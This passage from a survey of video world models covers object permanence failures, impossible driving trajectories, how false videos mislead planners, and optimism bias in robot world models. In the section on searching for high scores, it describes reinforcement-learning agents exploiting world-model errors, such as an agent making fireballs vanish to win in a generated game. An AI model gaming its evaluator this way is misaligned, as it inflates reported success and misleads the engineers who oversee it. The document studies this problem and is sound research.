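Losing her raises the error by only 2.4%, and a model could make up for that by drawing the road slightly more accurately. If a truck that fills a quarter of the frame vanished, the error would be seven times as large. These figures only illustrate the proportions, because real training measures the error in compressed codes and at many noise levels.

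According to *ConsisDrive* (2026), which presents a driving model, this imbalance causes small objects to change or lose their identity between frames. The paper proposes that, in a random share of the training steps, only the errors on foreground objects should count. Doing this in every step could make the generated roads worse.

Giving errors on objects more weight during training can lower overall video quality. *Alpha as an Efficiency Signal* (2026) compares two versions of a model that generates video with a transparency channel. The versions differed only in whether errors in the visible foreground counted for more. The weighted version did worse on a measure of overall video quality, scoring 185.8 against 172.3 (lower is better). That measure doesn't count vanished objects, so the weighting might still help with those.

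The same imbalance affects evaluation. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) replaces the ordinary pixel error with one that weights each pixel by how much it changes in the real video. This gives more weight to moving objects, but if a cup stands still in the real video and vanishes in the generated one, the error would barely increase, because the cup's pixels have almost no weight.

A small share of the error does not prevent learning, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, adapted six pretrained video models to show how a hanging lamp swings when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. A lamp that swings widely takes slightly longer per swing:

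$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

Here $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing and $\theta_0$ is the largest angle, in radians. The period grows by 7.1% as the largest angle increases from 10° to 60°. Most training clips showed small swings, so this effect made up only 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement. Five of the six models still reproduced it when given two seconds of earlier motion.

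This is good evidence that a model can learn a weak regularity, but it is not a clean test of small objects, because the training already included a version of the proposed remedy. Li and colleagues weighted foreground errors at 0.7 and background errors at 0.3.

Their models did worse with brief events. A rocking block suddenly loses speed when it hits the floor. In the generated videos, that loss was at most 31% of the correct amount, although the compressed codes preserved it almost exactly. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because an impact is over in an instant, while the lamp's slower swing affects every cycle. The same could apply to a car crash, where the first contact lasts only a few frames.

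### Imitating similar clips

A model that has learned that a ball keeps its speed should predict the ball's motion correctly at any speed. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this with simple 2D animations in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024; published at a conference in 2025). They trained models from scratch on up to 3 million clips of a ball moving steadily, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

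For steady motion within the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012. This is nearly perfect, since the measuring software has an error of 0.010 on correct videos. When the ball's speed or size was outside that range, the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably help. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 on 300,000 and 0.358 on 3 million.

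The errors looked like imitation of the training clips. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow and fast balls. When given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to make it slow or fast. In another, all the training balls were fast, and half the clips were mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. In the model's videos, a slow ball that started toward the right then sometimes turned around, apparently because the model treats a slow ball as similar to a fast one moving the other way.

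Kang and colleagues tested which features the models prioritize when matching training examples. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it a blue ball. The ball turned into a square right after the opening frames, and the same kind of change happened in all 1,400 test cases. The model gave color priority over shape, and tests of other feature pairs gave the full order of color, size, velocity and shape. Because a ball loses its identity when it becomes a square, imitating training examples can produce violations of object permanence even when nothing is hidden.

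The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second set of animations, each scene combined four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, which fell and collided. People then judged the models' videos of ten combinations left out of training. They rated 67% of the videos physically abnormal when the training data contained six combinations, 18% when it contained 30, and 10% when it contained 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60 combinations, the rate was 24%, so model size helped here as well.

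The number of clips also rose tenfold, from 0.6 million to 6 million, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. Variety probably mattered more. When the model trained on six combinations generated videos of those same six, only 3% were abnormal, which suggests that it had enough clips of each.

Li and colleagues' lamp experiment directly addresses these results and suggests that what was missing was pretraining. The lamps in their training clips had pendulum lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, while some test lamps measured 0.70 or 1.76 metres. A model that copied the nearest training lamp would have been 14% to 17% off. The lengths implied by the adapted Wan model's generated swings had a median error of at most 6.3%. The model also got the timing right when it animated a photograph of a real lamp, although its training clips were all computer-rendered.

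For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same clips. On scenes similar to those clips, their error was about half of Wan's. But with lamps outside the training range, they extrapolated in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan did so in all 36. Given a scene with three lamps, both models trained from scratch merged them into one lamp in the middle, where the single lamp had been in every training clip.

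Kang and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, so their findings may not apply to video world models built on large pretrained generators. However, the new result covers only pendulum lamps with lengths at most 17% outside the training range. Other evidence suggests that diffusion models don't extrapolate much further without pretraining. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a model placed an object correctly 49% of the time at 4.6 pixels outside the training range and 11% of the time at 5.8 pixels. At all but one of the object sizes outside the training range, the model still did better than it would have by copying the nearest training size.

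Models may also contain information about physics that does not show in the videos they generate. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the denoising process backward, from a finished clip to noise, and recorded the network's internal activity. They then trained a simple classifier to use that activity to tell possible events from impossible ones. With a small version of Wan, the classifier was right about 81% of the time on clips it had not been trained on. A classifier that received only the compressed codes did no better than chance (50%), so the information must arise inside the denoising network.

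This doesn't mean that the network uses the information when it generates video. Like the infants in the drawbridge experiment, the classifier only had to judge a finished event.

### No lasting record of hidden objects

Most video models keep no separate record of the scene. Xie and Alanwar's *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, published in October 2026, tests how long one of them, V-JEPA 2, retains information about a hidden object. The model's encoder turns the visible parts of a clip into codes, and its predictor predicts the codes for the missing parts.

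The test uses animations of a ball that moves along a straight line. At a certain moment, the strip ahead of the ball is missing from the model's input, and the predictor has to fill it in. Each scene has two versions that differ only inside the strip: the ball continues in one and vanishes in the other. The encoder separately processes both complete versions, which gives reference codes $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$. If $\hat z$ is what the predictor fills in, the score is

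$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert}$$

A positive score means the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. The score was positive in 92% of 60 scenes at the moment the ball disappeared from view, and in none 0.27 seconds later. In control scenes that never contained a ball, it was positive in 30% at the first of these times and in none at the second.

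The error comes from the predictor rather than the encoder. When the encoder could see the strip, a simple classifier could tell from its codes with 100% accuracy whether the ball was there. This shows only that the encoder registers a ball it can see. A stronger test put the ball in a box that closed. For the next 3.5 seconds, a classifier could still tell from the encoder's codes whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. But when the box opened after half a second, the predictor's output contained the ball in only 2% of scenes, according to a classifier trained on the encoder's codes.

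The loss is less complete than the fall from 92% to zero suggests. The average score moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, which was enough to put every scene below the cutoff. Xie and Alanwar also found a weak trace of the ball in the prediction throughout the test, but it was too faint to make the prediction resemble a scene with a ball.

Their results also suggest that object size is not the main cause, at least in this model. From about half a second on, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in only 1% to 3% of scenes, whether the ball's radius was 4 pixels or 32, a 64-fold difference in area.

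A better explanation may be that the predictor fills each gap using what surrounds it at that moment. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, one of the three model sizes kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. The other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds, so this can only be part of the explanation.

Several kinds of further training restored some permanence.

| Further training | What the model then kept | Remaining problem |
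|---|---|---|
| Real video with areas hidden from a random moment onward | A moving ball for 1.1 seconds and a still one throughout | It soon placed the moving ball where it was last visible |
| Real video with areas hidden throughout the clip | A moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds | It still lost balls that had stopped |
| Animations of balls entering boxes | A ball in a closed box in every scene | It often predicted a hidden ball even when later frames showed that there was none |
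| Real hands closing over added images of coins, mixed with other clips | A coin in a closed hand | Its score on the IntPhys benchmark fell below chance |

The box training took only 3,000 steps, but the model got its perfect score on clips made with the same animation software as the training clips. The test for the model trained on WROP scenes had a similar limitation. With real video as the background, the box-trained model's score fell to 85% to 97%. The hand training also worked on two people who were not in the training clips, with the coin present in 75% to 100% of cases, but that test had only four events. On a separate collection of magic tricks, the model predicted a coin in 56% of hands that held one and in about 40% of hands from which it had been removed.

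Higher benchmark scores don't show that a model has learned object permanence. The box training raised V-JEPA 2's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but a model given similar training without the box exercise reached 94.3% and did not keep balls in boxes. Even training on objects that jumped to a random place in every frame raised accuracy to 88.7%. On the harder IntPhys 2, the box training did not improve accuracy.

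V-JEPA 2 predicts codes rather than pictures, and Xie and Alanwar did not test any diffusion models. They did test Cosmos-Predict1, an older NVIDIA model that generates video codes in sequence. After about a second, the model still favored a ball in the box if the box had stayed in place, but not if the box had moved. This resembles the error in the turntable clip, where the cup moved away and the ball stayed behind.

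Li and colleagues' work shows that each new piece of video depends heavily on the frames before it. Their models generated two seconds at a time and passed only the finished frames from one piece to the next. When the researchers replaced those frames with correct ones, the error in the lamp's horizontal position after the first two seconds fell by 61% to 76%.

An incorrect starting state can also make a model appear not to have learned a physical law. When one adapted model started from a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, the lamp stayed at that angle in the generated video, as if there were no gravity. The lamp swung normally when the model instead started from two seconds of real motion that ended in the same position. Several real frames are therefore a better start for a rollout than one, because they also show motion. This helps less as the rollout continues, because the model's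 own frames replace the real ones.

### Impossible instructions

Sometimes a video model shows something impossible because it exactly follows a request that is physically impossible. For example, simulators and planning software can produce a path that takes one car straight through another. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhyGenesis, a system that corrects the path before generating the video.

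The correction network learned from crashes simulated in CARLA, a driving simulator with a physics engine. Each car's path up to the crash was extended at the same speed, as if nothing were in the way. The network learned to turn this false path back into the simulated one and to add height and tilt, since a car can lift or roll in a crash. In one example, the requested path goes through a guardrail, but in the corrected path the car hits the guardrail and stops. The correction should therefore preserve the crash, whereas a simpler fix might steer the car around the obstacle.

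In simulated crashes involving the camera car, the correction reduced the distance to the true path from 1.78 to 0.65. In crashes centered on another car, the distance fell from 1.05 to 0.86. The generator, based on Wan 2.1, then turns the corrected path into video. About half of its training clips are simulated, because real driving data contain few crashes.

Zhou and colleagues compared PhyGenesis with three older driving models. They also ran all four with the true path from the simulator, which lets readers check how much the impossible paths matter. The physics score runs from 0 to 1.

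| Model | Camera car crashes: impossible path | Camera car crashes: true path | Other car crashes: impossible path | Other car crashes: true path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMLVG | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| DiST-4D | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| PhyGenesis | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

PhyGenesis scores highest throughout, but giving the models a physically possible path hardly improves any of their scores. If impossible paths caused most of the errors, the older models should have done much better with the true paths. The older models' training on ordinary driving seems to matter more, along with differences between the underlying generators.

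The score may also be too coarse to show the effect. It averages four items from *WorldModelBench*, but only two concern physics (whether objects deform and whether they pass through each other), while the other two concern picture quality. A separate measure of how closely the videos resemble real ones did improve for all four models with the true path.

Removing parts of PhyGenesis had similar effects. Without the path correction, its physics score fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for crashes of the camera car and from 0.87 to 0.85 for other crashes. When the generator was trained without the simulated clips, the score stayed at 0.71 for crashes of the camera car and fell to 0.84 for other crashes. People noticed a larger difference. For crashes of the camera car, they preferred the full system 55% of the time, the version without the path correction 19% of the time, and the version without the simulated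 clips 27% of the time.

To test whether the gains carry over to real streets, Zhou and colleagues took scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings, and increased the camera car's speed until its path ran into something. PhyGenesis again beat the older models on physical consistency, but its correction had already been trained to fix paths that run through obstacles. Other impossible requests, such as a turn too sharp for the tires, would be a harder test.

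A driving model can also fail to follow a command that is physically possible. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenieDrive*, argue that models trained mostly on videos of cars going straight tend to continue straight when given a command to turn. Their system first predicts a 3D occupancy map, a grid that marks which parts of the space around the car are filled and by what kind of object. It bases this prediction on the current map, earlier maps and the driving command. It then projects the predicted map into each camera's view, and a video model fills in the appearance.

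In example clips, GenieDrive turned left and right as instructed. Two older models did worse. Vista barely turned left and stood still when told to turn right, and Epona went straight instead of turning right. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each model followed its instructions over a larger set of clips, but they do measure how well the predicted map overlaps with the real one. Averaged over the next three seconds, GenieDrive's overlap was 42.6%, compared with 39.7% for the best earlier system. At six seconds, which is further ahead than the training covered, the overlap was 23.7%, compared with 22.6% for the earlier system. All of these tests used nuScenes, so they don't show whether the gain holds in other cities or in crashes.

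The map explicitly records where things are, but a network predicts it, and nothing forces that network to keep every object in it. Yang and colleagues show that deleting a vehicle from the map also removes it from the video, so if the network dropped the hidden pedestrian from the map, she would be missing from the video too.

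## How can an impossible video lead to an unsafe action?

A generated video can hurt someone only if a person or program acts on it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves the robot too little time to stop. The planner works correctly but relies on false information. How an error leads to harm differs among the four uses of generated video.

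### From a false picture to a real movement

If a generated training clip shows a gripper lifting a cup it never touched, the inverse dynamics model estimates action labels from it that train the policy to close the gripper in the wrong place. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such clips by replaying the estimated movements in a physics simulator. In one case the task succeeded in the video, but in the simulator the gripper was in the wrong position and the task failed. Depth is one source of such errors, because a gripper and an object can seem to touch in the picture when one is behind the other.

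They then trained policies on different mixtures of clips. One policy pressed a real button in 75% of trials when all its training clips had passed the replay check, but in only 35% when half had failed. Its average success rate across seven tasks fell from 55% to 24%. Each task had only 20 trials. The bad clips also probably replaced good ones, so some of the drop may come from having fewer good examples.

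The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes generated training clips for two humanoid robots, which Google's Gemini screened for plausible movement using eight frames per clip. Checking the video alone is not enough, because the inverse dynamics model can mislabel even a flawless clip. *RoboCurate* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replays the estimated commands in a simulator and keeps a clip only if the robot moves the same way in the clip and the simulation. With 300 demonstrations for the final training stage, this filter raised average success on 24 simulated tasks from 22.7% to 29.3%, but with 1,000 demonstrations it made almost no difference (34.0% and 34.6%). Because the filter compares the robot's motion, it could still pass a clip in which the arm moves correctly but the cup jumps into the gripper.

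When a policy learns by trial and error inside a video model, it is rewarded for successes that are physically impossible. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated video in which a grasp succeeds, although the same grasp fails when the robot tries it. Training on that video makes the policy more likely to repeat the failing movement. The problem can grow during training because the policy changes and tries movements that were rare in the video model's training data. The policy can also retain what it learned from the error after engineers switch the video model off.

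*WoVR* reduces these errors by starting some rollouts just before the critical moment, so fewer generated frames precede it, and by training the video model further on runs by the improved policy. Average success on simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method without these safeguards reached 50.9%, so training in a flawed model can still help, although that method did not improve success on the longest tasks. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead reduces the influence of rollouts that a second network scores as unreliable.

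When engineers test a policy in a video model, the model's errors affect the result. *BridgeV2W* (2026) presents a model that tends to overestimate how often policies succeed, probably because it trained mostly on expert demonstrations. Its training data included few failures, so it tends to show policies recovering from small mistakes. Engineers may then approve a policy that should have failed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy and a model that share training data can also share blind spots. If neither was trained on scenes with pedestrians behind vans, the test is unlikely to reveal the gap.

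Planning leaves the least time to catch an error. In an example from *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026), a planner has to move the tip of a robot arm to a target. One model's sharp, convincing video shows the tip reaching the target, but the action fails. Another model's video of the same scene is blurred and shows a ghostly double of the arm, yet it leads the planner to the best available action. For vehicles, *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that if a model shows a dangerous action ending safely, the planner cannot tell that action from a cautious one.

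### How many unsafe plans get through

Mei and colleagues describe systems that reject an action if a generated video of it shows harm. How much this helps depends on how often the model shows a harm that would really happen.

In an invented example, a planner proposes 100 plans, 20 of them unsafe. The model wrongly rejects four of the 80 safe plans (5%) and accepts the other 76.

| Unsafe plans in which the video shows the harm | Plans accepted | Unsafe plans among those accepted |
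|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| 10% | 94 | 18 (19%) |
| 90% | 78 | 2 (under 3%) |

A model that shows the harm in only 10% of unsafe plans is almost useless as a safety check. The plans it accepts are nearly as dangerous as the original set, even though they have passed the check.

In another illustrative example, a car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Braking scores 0.6 because it takes extra time. Continuing scores 0.9 if the generated video shows no collision and 0 if it shows one. If the model includes the collision in one video out of ten, a planner that generates one video of continuing and picks the higher-scoring action will continue nine times in ten.

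Averaging over more videos makes this worse. The average score for continuing approaches $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, well above 0.6. With ten independent videos, the planner brakes only if at least four show the collision, which happens about 1% of the time. For braking to win on average, the model would have to show the collision with a probability $p$ such that

$$0.9\,(1-p) < 0.6, \quad\text{so}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

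More videos make an estimate less noisy, but they don't remove its bias, as Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues also point out.

### Why searching for the best score makes it worse

Real planners often compare many actions. Suppose a much better model misses the collision only one time in ten, but the planner tries ten slightly different ways of continuing, all of which would hit the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one video shows no collision is

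$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

That plan scores 0.9 and beats braking. With 50 candidates, the chance is over 99%. The search is supposed to find the best plan, but it also favors plans whose scores are too high because of errors. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) describes this as a form of the "optimizer's curse". The more candidates there are, the more likely one has an unusually large error in its favor.

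Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, also searches for high scores. In the best-known example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, then trained an agent entirely inside the generated game. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting, or that violated object permanence by making fireballs vanish as they formed.

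In the generated game with the least randomness, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a maximum of 2,100. In the real game it survived for 193, no better than an agent that moved at random (210). More randomness made the errors harder to exploit. At the best setting, the agent survived for 918 steps in the generated game and 1,092 in the real one. With even more randomness, the real score fell to 753. This agent could read the model's internal memory, which made the errors easier to exploit than they would be for a robot policy that sees only the generated pictures.

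*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces this use of "exploit" to a 1996 paper by Jeff Schneider on learning to control machines safely. "Model exploitation" became a standard term after Ha and Schmidhuber's work and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues. Later methods tried to keep policies away from situations the model predicts poorly. MOReL (2020), for example, treats situations where the model is very uncertain as dead ends.

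The 2026 paper defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average in reality, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The paper proves that such a pair always exists if policies can vary continuously, unless the model ranks every pair correctly or one of the two rankings treats all policies as equal. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, and the reversal may be too small to matter.

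The paper therefore also limits how large a reversal can be. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for the next state are off by at most $\delta$, and the policy plans over a horizon of $H$ steps. Rearranging the paper's formula gives the largest possible reversal:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta + H - 1}$$

With an error of one percentage point ($\delta = 0.01$), this is about 0.8 out of a possible 10 points over 10 steps, and about 50 out of 100 over 100 steps. These are worst cases, but they show why a model can be safe for short plans and unsafe for long ones.

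Experiments suggest that searching through more policies does not always do harm. Ariq and Ahmad ranked 45 policies for each of two simulated walking and running robots, using a learned model that predicts the robot's state instead of video. For one robot, the average loss relative to the best available policy was 75% larger when they chose the top-ranked policy from 32 candidates instead of 8. For the other, the loss was tiny and shrank. When they trained some of the policies further inside the model, real performance fell for both robots, but the predicted scores did not rise on average. Engineers therefore can't rely on suspiciously high scores to detect this problem.

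### Which errors change a decision

Many errors are harmless. If a planner scores only whether the gripper reaches the cup, a shadow that points the wrong way doesn't change the score. The same shadow could matter in closed-loop simulation if it made the policy misjudge a distance. An error matters if it changes which action ranks highest or hides a harm that should have ruled an action out.

An error that affects all options equally leaves the ranking intact. Suppose action A is really better than action B by a gap $g$, and the model overrates them by $e_A$ and $e_B$. The model still ranks A first as long as

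$$e_B - e_A < g$$

In the car example, braking is actually better by 0.6. If the video leaves out the collision, the model overrates continuing by 0.9 but scores braking correctly, so continuing ranks higher. If the model overrated both actions by 0.3, the car would still brake. Ariq and Ahmad found that wrong scores can still give mostly correct rankings. For the walking robot, the highest real score was 171 and the highest predicted score was only 136.5, but the model still put about 90% of policy pairs in the right order.

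A correct ranking is enough to choose between policies, but approving one also requires an accurate estimate of its success rate. If a model overestimates every policy's success rate by 10 percentage points, it will still rank them correctly, but a policy that succeeds 86% of the time will score 96% and pass a test that requires 95%. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore calls for evaluation models that preserve policies' success rates and risks as well as their order.

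Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, argue that a model should keep the distinctions that can change the answer to the question at hand and can drop the rest. A robot that pours honey has to tilt the glass for longer than one that pours water, so the liquid's thickness matters even if the two liquids look alike. For a truck on a flooded road, the depth of the water matters more than its reflections. A video can get the thickness or the depth wrong without violating physics.

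Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues propose a way to decide when to trust a model's choice. They estimate the model's error and how well its training data cover the available actions, then check whether another action could still be better. In a simulated task where a robot pushes objects across a table, decisions that passed this check were worse than the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for those that failed. Video quality did not predict which decisions were good. For actions missing from the data, the method calls for trying them and recording the result, but nobody can run such tests on real pedestrians.

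### False safety and false danger

False safety means that the video shows no harm from an action that would cause it, so someone can be injured. False danger means that the video shows a harm or failure that would not happen. This usually wastes time or money, or leads engineers to choose a worse policy.

*PrimeSim* (2026) compares two video models that evaluated the same eight robot policies. An adapted version of Wan 2.2 was too pessimistic about the three best policies. Their true success rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, but it predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best policy last of the three. The other model, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight correctly. Underestimates like these can go unnoticed for a long time, because engineers rarely test a policy they have rejected.

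False danger can also cause harm directly, for example if a car brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there and the car behind runs into it. A more cautious rule often reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Suppose the planner in the car example generates ten videos and brakes if any of them shows a collision. With the model that shows the real collision one time in ten, the car continues toward the pedestrian in 35% of cases instead of 90%. But if each video of a clear road has a 5% chance of showing a false collision, the car also brakes unnecessarily on 40% of clear roads.

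## How often do robot world models show success where the robot would fail?

Robot world models often show success where the robot would fail, at least when someone spoils the robot's action on purpose. In a benchmark from May 2026, nine of twelve models produced much the same ending after a spoiled action as after a good one in more than half of the tests. Researchers use the term "optimism bias" for the tendency to show success or safety after an action that would really fail or cause harm. The size of this bias varies widely. A model trained on altered actions showed success in only 12 of 144 runs that had failed, and some models make robots look worse than they are.

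### Six ways to spoil an action

Like BridgeV2W, most robot world models learn from few failures, partly because developers often filter them out. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that such a model combines what usually happens in a scene with a weaker influence from the action:

$$p(v \mid o_0, a) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o_0, a)$$

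Here $v$ is the video, $o_0$ the opening image and $a$ the action. Suppose the opening image shows a gripper above an apple, which makes a successful pick-up nine times as likely as a failed one. The action is a weak grip, which favors failure by 3 to 1. Combined, these give odds of 9 to 3 for success, so the model still shows success 75% of the time. The weak grip lowers that share from 90%, but not by enough.

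The benchmark defines optimism bias as

$$OB = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\hat v^-, g)\;\big|\;Y(v^{*-}, g) = 0\,\big]$$

$Y$ is 1 if a video shows the robot reaching the goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. The generated video of the spoiled action is $\hat v^-$, and $v^{*-}$ is what would really happen. Optimism bias ($OB$) is the share of failing actions that look successful in the generated video. The benchmark reports $1 - OB$, the share that still look like failures, as "failure preservation", so a higher score is better.

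Yang and colleagues build each test from a recorded action that worked, keeping the opening image and altering the commands in one of six ways.

| Spoiled action | Change to the commands | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Left-hand commands halved from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
| Early release | Left-hand commands cut to 2% between 40% and 80% of the way through | The object falls on the way |
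| Carry slip | Hand movements run ahead of the arm by a quarter of the clip | The gripper opens before the arm arrives |
| Shaking | Both arms oscillate three times around the moment of contact | No stable grasp |
| Tilted wrist | Both wrists turn by 0.8 radians (46°) | Poor contact |
| Overshoot | Left-arm commands 30% larger during the approach | The hand misses the object |

Every task gets the weak grip, the early release and one of the other four. Models that accept only text get a description instead, for example of a robot that lets go of an apple before reaching the crate.

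The published scores come from an AI judge, which uses a simpler test than the formula. It compares the normal video with the spoiled one at seven moments near the end and checks each time whether the object is in the same place or state. If most answers are "same", the pair counts as biased. The score therefore measures whether spoiling the action changed the ending. An unchanged ending is a false success only if the normal video ended in success.

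### Results for twelve models

The first six rows show models that receive robot commands, and the other six show models that receive text. Object consistency measures whether the handled object keeps its shape, material, size and color. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Object consistency | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2B | 21.3 | 14.0 | 48.7 |
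| DreamDojo-GR1, 2B | 43.3 | 92.0 | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14B | 38.7 | 18.0 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14B | 53.0 | 92.0 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2B | 30.5 | 68.0 | 17.5 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B | 30.3 | 54.0 | 15.4 |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14B (text) | 10.3 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| Wan 2.1, 14B | 51.7 | 58.0 | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2, 5B | 65.2 | 92.0 | 56.4 |
| Happy Horse | 92.0 | 96.0 | 56.4 |
| WanX | 77.2 | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 85.7 | 100.0 | 35.9 |

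A model that makes good pictures and completes tasks well can still score poorly on failures. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every normal task and kept objects largely intact, but when the actions were spoiled, the ending changed only about a third of the time.

The models that receive text had an easier test because the prompt usually describes the mistake. A planner sends a robot numerical commands with no such description, so the first six rows are closer to real use. Five of those six models score below 25. Cosmos-GR1 at 14 billion parameters scores 15.4 with commands and 30.8 with text.

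The samples are small. Eleven of the twelve failure scores match a whole number divided by 39, which suggests about 39 pairs per model. A single pair would then move a score by 2.6 points.

Some of the spoiled actions may also not fail. Yang and colleagues assume that all six changes cause failure, but a robot that normally grips an apple much harder than necessary could still carry it with half the force. Some of the text prompts even describe a recovery, such as one in which the hand overshoots the object and then corrects its position to grasp it. A model that followed this prompt could show a success, and the benchmark would count that as bias.

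The judge also misses biased cases. It agreed with human labels in 87.8% of 294 cases, but for Happy Horse it caught only a third of the cases that people had labeled as biased, so that model's 56.4 is probably too high. Human labels don't resolve the uncertainty, because the paper reports conflicting rates from its pilot study, with Wan 2.1's bias at 50% in one table and 3.4% in another. Yang and colleagues also warn that a low bias rate in the pilot did not make Wan 2.1 reliable, since its videos were often too poor to show a recognizable success.

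The main result still holds for models that receive commands. Every task included an early-release test, in which the hand commands drop to almost nothing while the robot is carrying the object. A model that scores 12.8 must have failed to show the consequences of most early releases, since they make up about a third of the tests.

### Why practice at success can make this worse

DreamDojo-GR1 is DreamDojo after further training on recordings of the GR-1, a humanoid robot. Those recordings mainly show successful episodes. For the smaller version of the model, the training raised task completion from 14% to 92% but lowered failure preservation from 48.7% to 23.1%. That means the ending changed in about 19 of 39 pairs before the training and about 9 after it.

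The rise in false successes was probably larger than this drop suggests. Before the training, 51.3% of the pairs had matching endings. But the model rarely completed a task even with normal commands, so most of those pairs must have shown two failures. If the 14% completion rate also applied to the scenes in the failure test, at most 14% of the pairs could have shown success twice. After the training, 76.9% of the pairs matched and the model completed 92% of normal tasks. At least

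$$76.9 + 92 - 100 = 68.9\%$$

of the pairs must then have shown success both times, including after the spoiled action.

The larger version's published failure preservation score was 12.8 both before and after the training, but its task completion rose from 18% to 92%. By the same calculation, false successes made up at most 18% of the pairs before the training and at least 79% after, a change the score doesn't reflect. Before the training, the model's main fault was probably that it barely responded to commands. In a separate set of videos from DreamDojo-14B, the robot jittered in place in two-thirds of the failed tasks.

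Using a larger model did not help either. The 14-billion-parameter DreamDojo scored far lower than the 2-billion-parameter version before the extra training, and still scored lower after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models lack examples connecting bad actions to bad outcomes, which adding parameters can't supply.

### From an object error to a false success

Many false successes begin at the moment of contact. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes videos in which the gripper misses an object but lifts it anyway. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows similar errors, including objects that stay in the air after losing their support. A judge that checks only the final position would mark the task as complete.

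Some of these errors violate physics in ways a careful viewer could catch. Others are physically possible, such as the ziploc slider that never slips or a weak grip that holds an apple all the way to the crate.

A vanished object more often makes a world model show failure where the robot would succeed. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy picks up the right object, but the object disappears before the robot can put it down. A judge that answers only "success" or "failure" counts this as the policy's failure. A disappearance would produce a false success if the task were to clear the object away, and would make an unsafe action look safe if the object were an obstacle.

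In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors affect a whole test. They ran a policy on a real two-armed robot and inside two video models, starting from the same scenes. The video models were PiL-World, which they built, and Ctrl-World, a 2025 model that several later papers use for comparison. Three people judged whether each attempt succeeded.

| Task | Success on the real robot | Success in PiL-World | Success in Ctrl-World |
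|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

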